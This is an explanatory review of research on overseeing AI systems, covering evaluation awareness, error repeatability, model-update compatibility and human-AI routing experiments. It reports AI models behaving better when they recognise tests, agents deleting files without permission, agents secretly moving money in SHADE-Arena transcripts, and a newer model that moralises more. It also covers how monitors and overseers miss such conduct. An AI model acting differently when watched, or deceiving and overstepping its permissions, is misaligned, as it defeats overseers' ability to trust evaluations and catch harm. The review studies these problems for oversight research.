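Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that test results lose their validity if models behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Their benchmark measures how reliably models spot tests and how easy each test is to spot.

This problem affects rehearsals as much as tests. Unlike an engine fire in a flight simulator, an overseen AI system might behave better because it recognises the rehearsal. Suppose an AI agent deletes files without permission in 2% of real jobs, never does so when it recognises a rehearsal, and recognises four rehearsals in five. Overseers would see an unauthorised deletion in one in 250 rehearsed jobs, compared with one in 50 real jobs. They would get little practice at catching these deletions and would think the agent safer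 than it is.

Models can already tell tests from real use to some extent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models sorted transcripts of tests and of ordinary use better than chance, although the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. It adds that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it are partly separate, so a model may detect a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to detect tests grows with model size.

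Some evidence suggests that behaviour changes too. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that observed covert behaviour fell after the training, but that the models also became more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites supporting evidence that explicit reasoning about being in a test can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them.

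Newer figures are hard to compare because developers measure different things. The most common method is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. By this count, Anthropic found significantly more awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 showed hints of awareness and a tendency to reason about how graders would mark its output, but that these had only modest effects on its behaviour. Another method is to examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic found signs in this activity that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

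Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's documentation, quotes the company as saying that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often tell them from real use without saying so. For Opus 4.8, *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic's count of remarks about being tested rose, while an automated audit suggested the opposite. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares remarks in safety tests with remarks in real traffic, which is better than counting them in tests alone. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the safety tests as in real use, except in a test of attempts to break its safeguards. The report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cautions that readings of internal activity can reflect a prompt's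 format rather than recognition of a test. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

More realistic staging makes a test harder for a model to recognize, but only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as an implausibly tidy set of files, from awareness that comes from the task. To tell the two apart, the institute collected records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for real work. An instructor can copy a real working environment, but many of the most dangerous failures would occur only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

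Evaluation awareness matters less for honest mistakes. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will probably give the wrong date in a rehearsal too. Instructors can also use recordings of real failures, which do not change when replayed. Recordings are therefore safer for practising on misconduct, but they contain only failures that somebody noticed at the time. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an audit method that produces a claim limited to the conditions of the test, whereas most evaluations produce a general score. An organisation that runs live rehearsals could similarly certify only that a team caught an agent's errors in rehearsals the agent may have recognised as tests.

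### Running the same model again

A failure is worth practising on only if it comes back. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error recurs when it attempts the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many runs, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. An error-incoherence of zero means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of one means its errors cancel out on average.

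Suppose a model writes a program afresh in each run, and 100 automatic tests check the result. It passes 70 tests in every run, fails 10 in every run, and passes the other 20 in half of the runs. An average run fails 20 tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the error is 0.20, the squared bias is 0.15 and the variance is 0.05, so the error-incoherence is 25%. Half of the failures in an average run may disappear in the next, but the error-incoherence is below 50% because a test the model fails half of the time contributes to bias as well as to variance.

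Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. In all of these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, even though its accuracy was about the same.

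An unusually long attempt is thus no more likely to be wrong, but if it is wrong, another attempt is more likely to give a different answer. Telling models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself does not seem to cause incoherence.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. An instructor who wants repeatable errors should therefore look first at easy tasks that a strong model still gets wrong. Errors in long, difficult tasks are less suitable for drills because the model may fail at a different point on the next run.

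But scatter makes an error easier to catch in another way. If an assistant runs the task several times and compares the answers, an unstable error will show up as a disagreement. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of o4-mini over several runs, variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs and bias stayed the same. Averaging ten runs therefore removes 22.5% of the error if variance makes up a quarter of it, and 72% if variance makes up 80%. Repeating the task works for questions and drafts, but not once an agent has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

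Rerunning also does not remove the stable errors, which were more than half of the total in the DeepMind study. Overseers need training on these errors most, and instructors can reproduce them because they are consistent.

It is unclear whether people are more stable than this. *The Hot Mess of AI* includes a survey in which some participants ranked AI models, well-known people, animals and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Subjects ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, among both the humans and the AI models. But the survey measured opinions. A fair comparison would have people repeat the same tasks 30 times, but they would remember their earlier answers.

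### Changes of wording and setting

A change in how users phrase a request can change how often a model fails. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by the AI Security Institute on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Scores on the institute's sycophancy scale differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question. An overseer who had practised on only one of these formats would not know how much sycophancy to expect in the other.

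This kind of instability is less troublesome than scatter between identical runs, because the overseer can see the condition that changes the error rate. If a model flatters more under one kind of wording, the description of the failure pattern can include that wording, and the overseer can look for it. To find such conditions, the instructor has to vary the wording of practice cases on purpose, since a pattern found with a single template may be specific to that template. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs for their science and general-knowledge questions, so these changes may explain some of the scatter they measured.

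### New versions

An overseer's experience with an AI system can become misleading when the system is updated, even if the new version is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A shorter version of that paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about the change, so she may follow the new version's wrong predictions for those patients.

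Their *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850. If the new version keeps 760 of the 800, its compatibility is 95%. It has fixed 90 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, so more than a quarter of its 150 errors are on cases where overseers have learned to trust the system. With the same accuracy, the new version could instead fix all 200 old errors and get 150 previously correct cases wrong. Its compatibility would then be 81%, and everything overseers had learned about where the system fails would be out of date.

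Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how updating an AI affects the people it advises. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could instead compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice also earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin erred, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better than before if the updated Marvin made no new kinds of error. If it did, they did worse than they would have without the update, until they learned the new pattern.

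A new Marvin that is more accurate can still reduce a player's earnings. A player who knows the old error pattern perfectly accepts the 80% of advice that is right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. If all the new Marvin's errors fall outside that pattern, a player who keeps the old habits still accepts 80% of the advice, but now 65 rounds in 100 bring a gain and 15 bring a loss, so average earnings drop to 0.2 cents per round.

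To see whether ordinary training produces compatible updates, the researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then trained replacements on 5,000. They used data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The replacements performed better in every case, on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases by risk. Their compatibility was often poor:

| Prediction | Compatibility, logistic regression | Compatibility, simple neural network |
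|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 72% | 53% |
| Credit risk | 66% | 63% |
| Death in hospital | 40% | 76% |

Developers can improve these scores. Bansal and colleagues added a training penalty for errors on cases that the old version had got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but a heavy one reduced performance noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty to each user's history, since a new error matters most to people who deal with that kind of case. The benefit varied widely between users, from about 4% for some to about 60% for another in one set of results.

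These classifiers are tiny by current standards, and a jump from 200 training examples to 5,000 is larger than most updates, so a new language model won't necessarily lose 60% of its predecessor's correct answers. But recent releases do exchange one kind of error for another. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 invents fewer facts and flatters less than Sonnet 4.6, though it is slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging or moralising. An overseer who had learned to discount the old model's praise might now need to question the new one's criticism. A customer cannot calculate compatibility from overall rates like these, because they don't show which individual answers changed.

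An organisation can measure compatibility by running both versions on a stored set of cases with known answers. It should first run the old version twice, because random variation between runs lowers the score even if the model hasn't changed. In the programming example, an average run passes 80 tests, made up of the 70 that the model always passes and ten of the 20 that it passes half of the time. A second run of the same model would pass the 70 again but only about five of those ten, so the model's compatibility with itself is 75 out of 80, or 94%. A new version that scores 94% may therefore have introduced no new failures.

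### How quickly an overseer's knowledge goes out of date

Developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic published an incident report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 followed within months. OpenAI released Astra that September as a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each release may leave most failure patterns unchanged, but overseers do not know which ones have stayed the same until somebody tests the new model.

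An overseer may well still be learning a system's errors from experience when a new version arrives. Players of the Marvin game saw about 15 errors in the first 75 rounds, and the pattern they had to learn involved only two visible features. An overseer whose system errs once in 1,000 outputs would need to read 15,000 outputs to see 15 errors. At five minutes each, that would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 weeks of full-time work.

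An instructor can collect errors faster by pooling what overseers find. Twenty people reading different outputs would come across 15 errors in less than two weeks. If they noticed only 30% of the errors they came across, collecting 15 would take about five weeks, and the collection would lean towards the errors that are easiest to see. Somebody then has to confirm the errors, look for a pattern, write the exercises and release staff from their normal work to do them. A large organisation with a good reporting system could manage this between versions, but a hospital department with two overseers would probably have to depend on the developer or on other users for a list of known failures.

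An organisation can also delay the update until its overseers have practised on the new version, as an airline trains a crew before putting it in an unfamiliar aircraft. This works only while the developer keeps the old version available, and the organisation has to put up with the old version's errors in the meantime. Delay is easiest to justify where an unfamiliar error could injure someone.

Human crews also change as people retire and recruits replace them, but the recruits tend to make errors that instructors have seen before. Some AI errors may also persist from one model version to the next. Errors shared by models from different developers are good candidates because they do not depend on the details of one model, though neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tracked individual errors across versions. An instructor can test each stored failure several times on the new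 version and keep the exercises for those that still occur.

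## Experiments on dividing the judging between people and AI

Overseers who can't relearn a system's weaknesses with every release may still catch its errors if somebody sends them the right cases and shows them useful material. Researchers have tested both kinds of help, and the early results were mostly discouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 studies and found that human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone, so they fell short of complementarity.

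However, a combination was more likely to succeed if the people were already more accurate than the AI, or if the AI completed only part of the task. Many oversight teams meet neither condition, because organisations tend to adopt AI raters that outperform the people available, and those raters usually give a complete verdict.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early example from oversight itself. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a language model, wrote critiques of computer code, and people used them to look for bugs. People did better with the critiques than without them, but no better than CriticGPT alone. Critics that report more of the real bugs also tend to report more bugs that don't exist.

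Three later studies tried to do better on tasks closer to everyday oversight. Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them, so they are not fully independent, although the second and third report much weaker results than the first.

### Fact-checking with and without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by routing sentences between the model and 475 crowdworkers, who had no AI help. The human judgment on each sentence was the majority view of several raters, 5.5 on average. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of all the sentences and majorities on 80.6%, so an organisation with one overseer per case should expect a smaller gain. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold, 0.62, on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. This probably inflates the gain a little, though a range of other thresholds also beat the model alone.

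They then asked what to show the people who receive the difficult cases. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw at least part of the fact-checking model's output, which had five parts: search results, quotations selected as evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score.

Eight groups saw different selections from these parts. The ninth saw a simple debate between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The interface warned raters that the model's summary and evidence could mislead them.

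Only one display significantly improved raters' overall accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. It showed search results and evidence, without reasoning or a verdict. Raters who saw it were right on 73.3% of the sentences, compared with 69.3% for those who worked alone. The table compares the main displays with unassisted work, separating cases where the model's verdict was right from those where it was wrong.

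| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0%, from 61.5%) |
| Overall verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
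| All five parts | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the verdict with its reasons did best when the model was right. But the model was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, and in those cases raters who saw the same display did significantly worse than if they had worked alone. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw the confidence score beside the verdict also followed the model too often, even though the score was never above 62% on these sentences.

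A bare verdict did not mislead people significantly, but a verdict with either reasons or a score did. The reasons or score may make the verdict look as if someone has already checked it. Raters who see only evidence have to draw the conclusion themselves. Evidence can also be useful when the model's verdict is wrong, because the model may have found the right page but misread it. Jain and colleagues raise this possibility, and note that they classified cases only by the final verdict, without checking whether the evidence was sound.

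The debate avoided over-reliance, but it did not help raters when the model was right. Raters may have ignored it, since it had twice as much text as the next longest display. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate as a method.

Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again, mainly to collect enough ratings for majority votes. There was also good reason to repeat the test, because comparing nine displays with one baseline makes it more likely that a significant result will arise by chance. In this round, 264 people took part, and their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majorities in the first round. The difference of about 37 sentences raised the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%.

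### Why the help stopped helping

The repeat round was open to everyone who had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have inflated its result. A further round with the same pool of raters suggests that it did. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the low-confidence sentences to these practised, unassisted people gave 90.3%. About half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% therefore appeared without AI assistance, though this comparison is rough because the number of ratings per sentence differed between rounds.

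With practised raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences. The display with all five parts made these raters significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. This makes sense if practised raters already find most of what the model would show them, because they then gain less from it when it is right but can still be misled when it is wrong.

It is less clear what the raters had learned. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and about 13 in the last, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more care. But the later figure includes assisted raters, who had more to read.

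The best display for a new overseer may be the wrong one for the same person a few months later. Organisations should therefore compare displays again as their overseers improve, especially displays that include verdicts. Routing kept its advantage better than assistance did in these experiments, as it still outperformed both the model and the people after practice.

Routing was also necessary for the assistance to produce complementarity. When assisted people rated every sentence, they did better than unassisted people but worse than the model, because the model was extremely accurate on the large share of sentences where it was confident.

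### A wider range of tasks

Sentences that people can check with a search engine favour human judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources, including questions about long stories, graduate-level science problems, factual questions that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving somebody. The AI rater, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times. About 420 crowdworkers answered the same items, with three to five people on each. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

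Xu and colleagues left out 300 items from one source because the AI was right on 98.3% of those in the test portion. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the confidence thresholds and tested the result on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of those, and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule was right on 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or four items, more than the AI alone. They estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

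A perfect router would have reached 77.8% accuracy, because the people were right and the AI wrong on 85 items (8.9%). The actual router sent only nine of those 85 to people. The AI's average confidence on the 85 was 65%, lower than on the items it got right (77% to 81%) but higher than on the items that both it and the people got wrong (52%). Routing by low confidence therefore tends to send people items that they cannot answer either. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have raised accuracy only to 69.5%.

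Confidence was least useful on the transcripts involving deception. A good confidence score is usually higher for a randomly chosen right answer from the AI than for a randomly chosen wrong one, while a useless score is higher only half of the time. On these transcripts, the right answer had the higher score about 50% of the time, and none of the 39 ways of calculating or adjusting confidence that Xu and colleagues tried did appreciably better.

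This is unfortunate, because people had a lot to contribute on deception tasks, which made up 19% of the test items but 33% of the cases that only people got right. In one set of transcripts, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to make the user do something risky. People noticed when the assistant steered the conversation towards obtaining a researcher's email address, whereas the AI judge noticed suspicious links. In another set, an AI agent did office work and sometimes carried out a harmful side task. People noticed conduct that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI judge noticed details such as payments that did not match the instructions.

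Some of the apparent disagreement between people and the AI may reflect how the second set, SHADE-Arena, was labelled. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed the harmful task, and innocent if it did not. An agent that tried and failed would therefore count as innocent, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong.

### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the items where the AI was least confident. In *top-2 assistance*, the rater sees the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then decides. On 122 test items, this raised the accuracy of individual raters from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

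Most of the gain came from items the AI had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI had got wrong, the rise from 19.3% to 24.6% was not statistically significant. Raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. Their averages don't quite show that, because on the items the AI got wrong, people did no worse with the suggestions than without them. Even if people use an assistant sensibly, it will help more when it is right. The better evidence is that on 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, both suggestions and the assisted majority were wrong, although the unassisted majority had been right. Several of these items were tedious to solve, such as deeply nested logical expressions, and raters seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut.

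Suggestions worked best when they made an answer easier to check. A person who has lost track of a long story can test a specific hypothesis by going back to the relevant passage. Similarly, an AI warning about deception sometimes led people to look again at behaviour they had dismissed as harmless. But raters tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

### How delegation lost the question

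The other method, *subtask delegation*, is based on the idea that AI should do part of a task instead of all of it. GPT-5-mini divided each item into subtasks, about nine on average, answered each one and stated its confidence. A person had to answer any subtask where that confidence was below 80%, and could correct GPT-5-mini's answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

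This worked on factual questions with several steps. For example, a person can identify a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events by looking up each fact separately. On 20 such questions, delegation got 55% right, compared with 45% for majority votes of unassisted people and 30% for the AI alone. Delegation also beat unassisted people on questions about long stories, but this is little evidence for the value of human input, because the AI passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people and the final score was the same as the AI's own.

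Delegation got all 17 deception test items wrong, although the unassisted majority had been right on nine and the AI alone on 14. The failures came from how GPT-5-mini divided the work. In one transcript, a supposed gardening tutor was trying to get the user to click on a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 confidently, so the human was not required to answer any. In neither case did GPT-5-mini include a subtask for checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

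A score of zero is surprisingly low for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the transcripts in the full collection were innocent, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" would probably have got some of the 17 right. The final step may sometimes have answered the gardening questions without giving a verdict. This is an inference from the scores, but it would fit with the original question having disappeared.

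Xu and colleagues propose having the AI create subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behaviour in a given passage fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. The second proposal is closer to the evidence display in the fact-checking study, since the overseer sees what the AI found and still has to judge the whole conversation.

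Delegation can also fail even when the subtasks are sensible. On 12 graduate-level science questions, delegation was 8% accurate, compared with 50% for majority votes of unassisted people. The AI sometimes answered every step confidently and wrongly, and the final step could not correct the errors. The human score may be inflated because the right answer was always the first option and people chose that option unusually often.

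### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues built on both earlier studies. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 items, most of them related to AI safety. For example, raters decided whether an AI's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The main AI raters were Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

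The people and the AI were about equally accurate. Committees of three unassisted people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet on 65.3%. They often made mistakes on different items, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%, an opportunity of 12.7 percentage points over Sonnet alone.

The study also suggests that people can be a better second opinion than another AI, which supports the idea that a mediocre judge can be a valuable partner if its errors are unusual. On the test items, correctness had a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 between people and either model. A perfect router choosing between the two models would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one choosing between a model and people. The human committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate overall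 than either model.

### What happened to the human corrections

Shi and colleagues adapted both forms of assistance from the previous study. Sonnet supplied three possible answers with short reasons. The interface put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage people from just accepting the model's top answer. Gemini ran a new version of delegation that required it to explain how each subtask related to the original question and allowed it to divide unresolved subtasks further.

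Neither method changed overall human accuracy much. With three suggestions it was 61.7%, and with delegation 64.5%, compared with 62.5% without help. But the averages conceal a large change in which items people got right:

| Human committees' accuracy | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet was wrong (three suggestions) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Where Gemini was wrong (delegation) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

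On items the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, but this doesn't help a perfect router, which would already use the models' answers on those items. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and human accuracy on those fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This implies that the share of all items on which a router could gain by choosing the human over Sonnet shrank from 12.7% to about 7%.

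In one example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips. It mentioned the tips in a report to its manager and said it had considered them without acting on them directly. The reference answer was "not deceptive", because the report disclosed the tips. Three unassisted raters agreed. Three assisted raters saw one suggestion that the agent was hiding the real basis for the trade and another that it had partly disclosed it. All three called the report deceptive, with less confidence on average than the unassisted raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send this item to people, which would have corrected the error with unassisted raters but not with assisted ones.

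When Sonnet's favourite suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies. Hiding Sonnet's order of preference did not make them choose independently. The reasons given with the suggestions may have revealed the order, or the same wrong answer may persuade people for the same reasons that the model ranked it first.

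The delegation method often left people with little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Raters were in effect reviewing a chain of Gemini's verdicts. In one case comparing two similar replies to a user, every step favoured the reply Gemini preferred, and all three raters chose it. Three unassisted people had chosen the other reply, which the original user had also preferred.

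Some of the harm arose because the assistants could not search the web, while the models that Shi and colleagues used for comparison could do so on the factual questions. On one set of factual questions, the three suggestions lowered human accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. Assistants with search might do less harm. On a set about when to treat groups of people differently, both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points. The average therefore combines large gains and large losses, so an organisation needs to measure the effect on its own task.

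### Routing when the AI is consistently wrong

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing. For each one, they picked the routing policy that did best on the test items, a choice that should favour routing. The average result was still 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

That comparison is strict because the better source was sometimes the AI and sometimes the people, depending on the dataset, and an organisation with a new task would not know which to choose. Across all 3,163 test items, a simple rule that picked the more confident side was 67.9% accurate, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet and 64.6% for unassisted people. Routing produced a small gain over using one source for everything, but achieved little of the gain that was possible.

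On household robot tasks with clearly specified actions and objects, unassisted people correctly refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the router scored this as full confidence. Even when all three people agreed, their confidence only tied with Sonnet's, and ties were settled in favour of the AI. This rule discarded 39 correct human refusals on dangerous tasks.

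More elaborate methods were not reliably better. Shi and colleagues fitted a router that used both sides' confidence. With Gemini, it always chose the AI and so missed all 418 available corrections. They also read confidence from the internal activity of an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and trained add-ons to predict its errors. These methods helped on some datasets, but none consistently beat the better source.

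They also tried using the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found. A language model read each question and assigned it to people or the AI by following written rules, such as giving people social manipulation and simple web searches and giving the AI technical sabotage. On average, this scored about one percentage point below using the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. It helped on one set of deception questions and hurt on the questions about culture. Written rules about what people are good at may therefore hold for the dataset where the pattern was observed but fail on another.

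Assistance also made routing harder. Raters who used delegation reported more confidence, so the router chose their answers more often, even though they corrected fewer of the AI's errors. The system with assisted raters was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the one with unassisted raters, but the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero.

### Why the first study gained more

The following table compares routing to unassisted people, using each study's test items and majority votes. For the third study, it shows the results with Sonnet.

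| Study | AI alone | People alone | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% |

None of the studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation of the differences is an inference. The size of the gap between people and AI cannot fully explain them, because the gap was smallest in the third study, where routing gained less than in the first.

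How much routing helps probably depends heavily on the task. In both later studies, it did comparatively well on factual questions that people could answer by searching. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the fact-checking study. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet scored 81.2% and unassisted people 80.4%, while choosing the answer from the more confident side gave about 86%. With Gemini, which was already right on 89.2%, the same rule added only 0.4 points. People with a search engine can find information that the AI missed, but they have no comparable resource for deciding whether a transcript shows deception.

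When the AI was unsure, people did better than it in some studies but not in others. In the fact-checking study, people were better than the model on the low-confidence sentences. On the low-confidence items in the study by Xu and colleagues, people did slightly worse, scoring 35.2% against the AI's 37.7%. In the third study, the result depended on the dataset. When Sonnet's five answers were split, people were right in most of the disagreements on questions about culture, but Sonnet was right in most of them on a set of reasoning puzzles. Jain and colleagues had only one kind of task and took 50 samples from a model trained for it, so a single confidence threshold could work reasonably well. A router that handles many tasks needs information on how good people are at each of them, as well as how unsure the AI is.

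The people in the table worked without help, so the form of help cannot explain the differences there. It may explain why assistance added two points in the first study and did so little in the later ones. The first study's display showed people evidence without the verdict, while the later methods showed them possible answers or verdicts on parts of the question. Neither of the later studies tested evidence alone, so nobody knows whether it would have preserved more human corrections on their tasks. The first study tested evidence alone mainly where the model was unsure. Shi and colleagues recommend trying it on a model's confident errors, which a confidence-based router never sends to people.

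The way Jain and colleagues chose their threshold may also explain some of the gap, since the later studies chose theirs using items outside the test.

The third study's evidence on assistance is also limited, despite the large sample, because the comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the unassisted and assisted judgements in separate recruitment rounds, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. For example, only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgements on the household robot. Assistance is still the most likely cause of the fall in human corrections, because the fall is large and appeared with both methods. Each method also used a different model, so the study cannot show which method was better.

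Small errors in handling the data could also have changed the result. The software that read the raters' answers at first rejected 25.8% of the unassisted responses on the culture questions, because people working alone had typed their answers in various formats. It rejected almost none of the responses from delegation. These rejections accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset until the researchers corrected the error.

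All three studies used crowdworkers. Specialists might catch many more errors on scientific questions, and Xu and colleagues expect the results could look very different with them. But specialists may resemble the practised fact-checkers, who no longer benefited from assistance and did worse when they saw the model's full output. A display tested on crowdworkers may therefore not suit an organisation's experts.

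### Asking for a judgement before showing advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied ways of making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, such as requiring an initial decision before showing the advice, so that the advice cannot sway that decision. These measures can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues propose that overseers also decide before seeing the AI's advice, but none of the three studies tested this.

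Having overseers judge a case before they see the AI's advice could help even if they still give in to the advice afterwards. The organisation would have a record of their independent judgements, which a router could use. The organisation could also see which overseers changed a right answer to a wrong one, and on what kinds of cases.

Disagreement between the first judgement and the AI's would also be a reason to look again, but the figures from Shi and colleagues suggest that it would be a fairly weak sign of error. Unassisted people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A specialist who reviewed all of these disagreements would look at about 28% of the items and find about 37% of Sonnet's errors, compared with 28% for a random sample of the same size. Reviewing the items on which Sonnet and the people gave different wrong answers would catch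 some more errors, but would still miss the many mistakes on which they agreed.

Asking overseers for their own answer first takes time, because they have to think through each case without help. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people spent did not consistently come with better accuracy. An organisation could start with a small set of cases whose answers it knows and randomly assign overseers to see the evidence either before or after they commit to an answer. It should score the two groups separately on the cases the AI gets wrong.

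## Experiments on teaching overseers where an AI fails

An organisation can also train its overseers to expect the AI's mistakes, most directly by letting them see it fail before they depend on it. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper tested this in 2006 with an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated control system. During training, the aid gave one group some false diagnoses, while another group was only told that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the people who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did no extra checking when the aid reported no faults, even though it might have missed one.

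### Missed alarms and false diagnoses

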